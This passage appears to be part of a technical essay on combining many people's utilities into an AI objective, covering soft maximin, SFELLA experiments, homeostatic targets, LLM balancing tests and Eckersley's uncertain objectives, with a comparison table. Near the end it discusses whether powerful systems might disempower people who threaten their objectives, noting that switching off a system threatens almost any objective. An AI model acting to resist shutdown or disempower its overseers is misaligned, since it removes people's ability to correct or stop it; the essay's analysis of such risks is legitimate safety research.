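On the network links, the best share for the third user is 1/2 − ln 2/(2κ) if κ is above about 0.69, and zero otherwise. The share is 0.15 at κ = 1 and 0.47 at κ = 10, so it grows gradually instead of jumping. Training should also be steadier than with a sum of logarithms, because the slope for each person always lies between 0 and 1.

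Any curved formula causes another problem when a program estimates utilities from samples. Suppose somebody's true average utility is 1, but small samples put it at 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. Under log utility the slope should be 1, but the program's estimates average 1.33. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a correction that lets the program halve its distance from the best achievable score with only about four times as many samples, so this problem looks manageable.

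The population test is harder to pass. If the person at −20 leaves, W rises from −18.9 to 0. Dropping the 1/n from the formula makes this worse, because removing anyone, however happy, then raises W.

### Soft maximin

Formulas that favour the worst-off without ignoring everybody else are sometimes called soft maximin. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) includes one because its learning method requires a continuous and differentiable objective, which the minimum is not. A common version is an average that weights a person with welfare u in proportion to e^(−u/T), where T sets how soft the rule is.

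This version has the serious flaw that its score can fall when someone gains. At T = 1, utilities of (0, 1) score about 0.27 and (0, 5) about 0.03, because the better-off person's weight falls faster than their utility rises. An optimiser that couldn't help the first person would keep the second person's utility at about 1.28. The Kolm–Pollak function avoids this, since it rises whenever anyone gains.

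Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested several other versions in small simulated worlds. They combined objectives, such as finishing a task and avoiding side effects, but note that each objective could instead represent one person's preferences. Their preferred function, SFELLA, scores each objective x as

ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

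and adds up the scores. Offsetting a loss of 1 on one objective takes a gain of about 4.6 on another. Offsetting a loss of 2 takes about 590, and a loss of 3 about 190 million. A change of unit that turns a loss of 1 into a loss of 3 therefore turns an ordinary trade-off into something close to a ban.

Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with a lexical rule that first brings side effects within a threshold and then maximises task performance. In one world, the program had to deliver bottles that broke if it dropped them. Early in training, when the program still made many random moves, the lexical rule sometimes made every way of finishing the job look too risky, and progress stalled for about 2,000 episodes. SFELLA always gave both objectives some weight and kept learning. It learned faster in three of the four worlds, but the lexical rule did better in the fourth, a box-pushing puzzle.

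They also applied the scale test directly by multiplying the rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100. They expected SFELLA to cope better than a threshold tuned to one scale, but the support for this was mixed. When they rescaled the reward for avoiding side effects, SFELLA did better in 5 of 16 cases and worse in 2.

Another of their functions squared the side-effect score and counted the result as a penalty, on the assumption that the score was never positive. But the scores in the simulated worlds measured changes in side effects, so repairing damage gave a positive score. The function penalised this as if it were more damage, and it did worse than a simple sum.

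In another experiment, the program needed food and drink and could also collect gold. Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with the sum of −exp(−x), which ranks known outcomes exactly as the Kolm–Pollak function does at κ = 1. When they raised the value of gold to 16 times its starting level, the exponential program visited the gold less often than it did at two to four times the starting level. SFELLA collected about 413 more units of gold over the last 5,000 steps but did slightly worse on food and drink. Strong protection against losses can thus make a program almost indifferent to large gains.

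Adding 1 to each term of the exponential sum didn't change the program's behaviour, as expected with a fixed number of objectives. It would matter a lot if the number could change, because every additional objective lowers the total without the 1, whereas every additional objective above zero raises the total with it. The constant works like a critical level, but these experiments don't test that effect.

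*AETDICE* (2026) reports on a simulated walking robot that maximised a ratio which grows without limit as its denominator approaches zero. Strong optimisation made the robot collapse, and adding a separate utility for safety prevented this.

In ordinary training, the choice of formula may matter much less. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) scored language models' answers on 12 principles, such as factuality and relevance, and combined the scores in seven ways, including the minimum, the median, the product and a weighted sum. All seven beat training on a single overall score, but the differences between them were indistinguishable from noise. This is consistent with the common formulas agreeing on ordinary cases. The models were small and are now old, and the prompts were everyday requests, so the result is weak evidence about strong optimisation at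 the boundaries.

### Objectives with a "too much"

Another repair changes the utilities without changing the formula that combines them. In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) describes simulated worlds where some objectives have a target, as hunger and thirst do, and overshooting it is as much a failure as falling short. Other objectives have no upper limit but bring diminishing returns. Pihlakas suggests that targets would prevent utility monsters, since no being would benefit from unlimited resources. This works for a fixed number of beings, but it doesn't stop a system from creating more of them, which is what Shulman and Bostrom feared with digital minds.

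Describing such an objective to a language model doesn't ensure that the model pursues it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple 100-step tasks with rewards reported as text. Both could usually keep one quantity near its target, but they often failed with two. In one run, GPT-4o mini was 287 units above the target for one resource by step 28, then consumed more and more of it, up to 325 units in a step, and finished 10,978 units above the target. In a task with diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by splitting ten units a step between two goals. By the eleventh step it was putting all ten into one, and the totals ended at 1,076 and 154. Explicitly reminding the models to balance the goals helped but didn't eliminate the problem.

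Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that training on a plain sum of rewards taught the two models they tested to pursue one objective at a time. Their experiments can't confirm this, because the models may have copied their own recent answers. The study also ran only ten trials of each task, and far more capable models have since replaced both.

### Uncertain objectives

All these repairs keep a formula that ranks every pair of outcomes. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't use such a formula. Arrhenius's theorem implies that any complete ranking of populations violates some strongly held ethical principle. Learning the ranking from human choices doesn't help, because those choices contain the same conflicts. Since people disagree about which principle to give up,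 Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build one answer into a machine, and recommends objectives that leave some comparisons open or assign probabilities to them.

Impossibility theorems of this kind can be written as cycles. In Huemer's three worlds, A+ seems at least as good as A, and Z seems at least as good as A+, but A seems better than Z. Eckersley proves that an AI system must leave at least two comparisons in any such cycle open. Leaving open only the comparison between A and Z isn't enough, because the other two judgements imply that Z is at least as good as A.

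Probabilities have a similar limit. Whichever complete ranking is correct, it violates at least one of the three judgements. The probabilities that it violates each judgement must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more. In a cycle with n steps, at least one is 1/n or more.

The system still has to do something when its objectives conflict. Eckersley suggests that it could wait, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, or treat the open options as equally good, but accepts that none of these is ideal. Waiting also affects patients who need treatment. Asking a human makes somebody responsible, but that person faces the same conflict, and a system that makes thousands of decisions a day can't ask about all of them.

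People who disagree about which power mean to use could at least compare a few policies. Kim and colleagues give a method that finds a small set of policies such that, for every power mean with p up to 1, at least one policy achieves a chosen share of the best possible score. In a health example, three policies were enough for a 60% share. However, the method needs positive rewards, and its upper bound on the number of policies grows as the smallest possible reward approaches zero.

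Treating open options as equally good can lead a system round a cycle. Take the earlier critical range from 0 to 4, and suppose a system is choosing between plans for a new settlement:

| Plan | Score if the critical level is 0 | Score if it is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| X: one person at 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Y: three people at 2 | 6 | −6 |
| X−: one person at 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

X is better than X−, but neither can be ranked against Y. The system may therefore swap X for Y, then Y for X−. It would now give up a little wellbeing to get X back, and the sequence could start again.

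A system can prevent this by keeping a record of the plans it has given up and never accepting a plan worse than one of them. It will then refuse to move from Y to X−. But its choices will depend on its history, and a copy that started with Y would be free to accept X−, so all copies would have to share one record. Eckersley also mentions record keeping, for systems whose learned comparisons are too patchy to form a consistent ranking.

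A system that assigns probabilities to rankings can cycle among options even when it is nearly certain of each comparison. Suppose it considers three rankings equally likely: A above B above C, B above C above A, and C above A above B. It is two-thirds sure that A is better than B, that B is better than C, and that C is better than A. Offered one pair at a time, it would keep swapping. Eckersley suggests that the system act only when the best option leads by some margin and ask for supervision otherwise, which would stop this cycle if the margin were large enough. But in a ten-step cycle of the same kind, the system could be 90% sure of every step.

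Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain objectives won't disempower people, unless those people probably threaten a wide range of the system's objectives. Nobody has proved this. The exception is also large, because switching a system off would prevent it from achieving almost any objective it might have.

### The repairs compared

The table covers the repairs above and in earlier sections. Its verdicts come mainly from the formulas and worked examples, because few of these repairs have undergone all three tests in a real system. "No effect" means the result depends on the formula the repair is added to.

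| Repair | Scale test | Extremes test | Population test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count people above zero, then maximise the product | Fails: a tiny shift in one zero changes the count | Fails: one person can lose a lot to lift another just above zero | Fails: rewards adding people just above zero |
| Add a constant before multiplying | Fails: the result depends on the constant and the unit | Partly: removes the veto, but the constant decides trade-offs | No effect |
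| Power mean with p = 1/2 | Fails: needs a zero and cannot take negative values | Partly: limits the effect of a zero, but large gains can outweigh it | Fails: rises when someone at zero leaves |
| Rescale each person's utility by its range | Partly: needs no fixed zero or unit, but depends on the options available | Fails: can leave someone with nothing, as the sum can | No effect |
| Leximin | Partly: ignores changes shared by everyone | Fails: a tiny difference to the worst-off decides | Fails: improves when the worst-off leave |
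| Rank-weighted sum | Partly: ignores a shared shift or unit | Partly: limits each person's weight, but can exclude someone | Fails: improves when the worst-off leave |
| Kolm–Pollak function | Partly: ignores a shared shift but not a new unit | Partly: favours balance, but one large loss dominates | Fails: improves when the worst-off leave |
| Soft maximin (SFELLA) | Fails: depends on zero and unit | Partly: favours balance, but one large loss dominates | Fails: every addition above zero raises the total |
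| Targets instead of unlimited objectives | Fails: needs a target on a known scale | Partly: no being benefits from unlimited resources | Fails: the system can create more beings |
| Bounded utility | Fails: the ceiling depends on the scale | Partly: stops long shots but neglects large differences near the limit | Partly: limits the gain from adding people, but unaffected people matter |
| Ignore tiny probabilities | No effect | Partly: stops long shots but neglects real risks | No effect |
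| Lexical threshold with a tolerance | Fails: both depend on the scale | Partly: protects what matters most, but small tolerated risks add up | Partly: can block the repugnant conclusion, but some versions favour extinction |
| Group prioritarianism | Partly: the logarithmic version ignores each group's unit | Partly: protection depends on the curve | Partly: can protect humans from replacement, but depends on how people define groups |
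| Critical level | Fails when the population can change | No effect | Partly: blocks vast populations of barely good lives, but can favour adding bad lives over good ones |
| Critical range | Partly: allows for doubt about the level | No effect | Partly: leaves hard cases open, but new lives can cancel out terrible losses |
| Sakamoto's two-part rule | Fails: needs a meaningful zero | Fails: one person at zero can ruin any outcome | Partly: avoids the repugnant and sadistic conclusions, but keeps the veto |
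| Distributionally robust optimisation | Fails: the cutoff depends on the scale of losses | Partly: limits each group's loss, sometimes at a high cost to others | Partly: retains small groups, but more people may leave overall |
| Learned terminal-state value | Partly: can cancel the effect of a constant added to every reward | No effect | Partly: works for a task with one kind of ending, but not for the value of never existing |
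| Uncertain or partial objectives | Partly: can include doubt about zeros and units | Partly: rules out only what is clearly worse | Partly: leaves conflicts open, but needs a record to avoid cycles |
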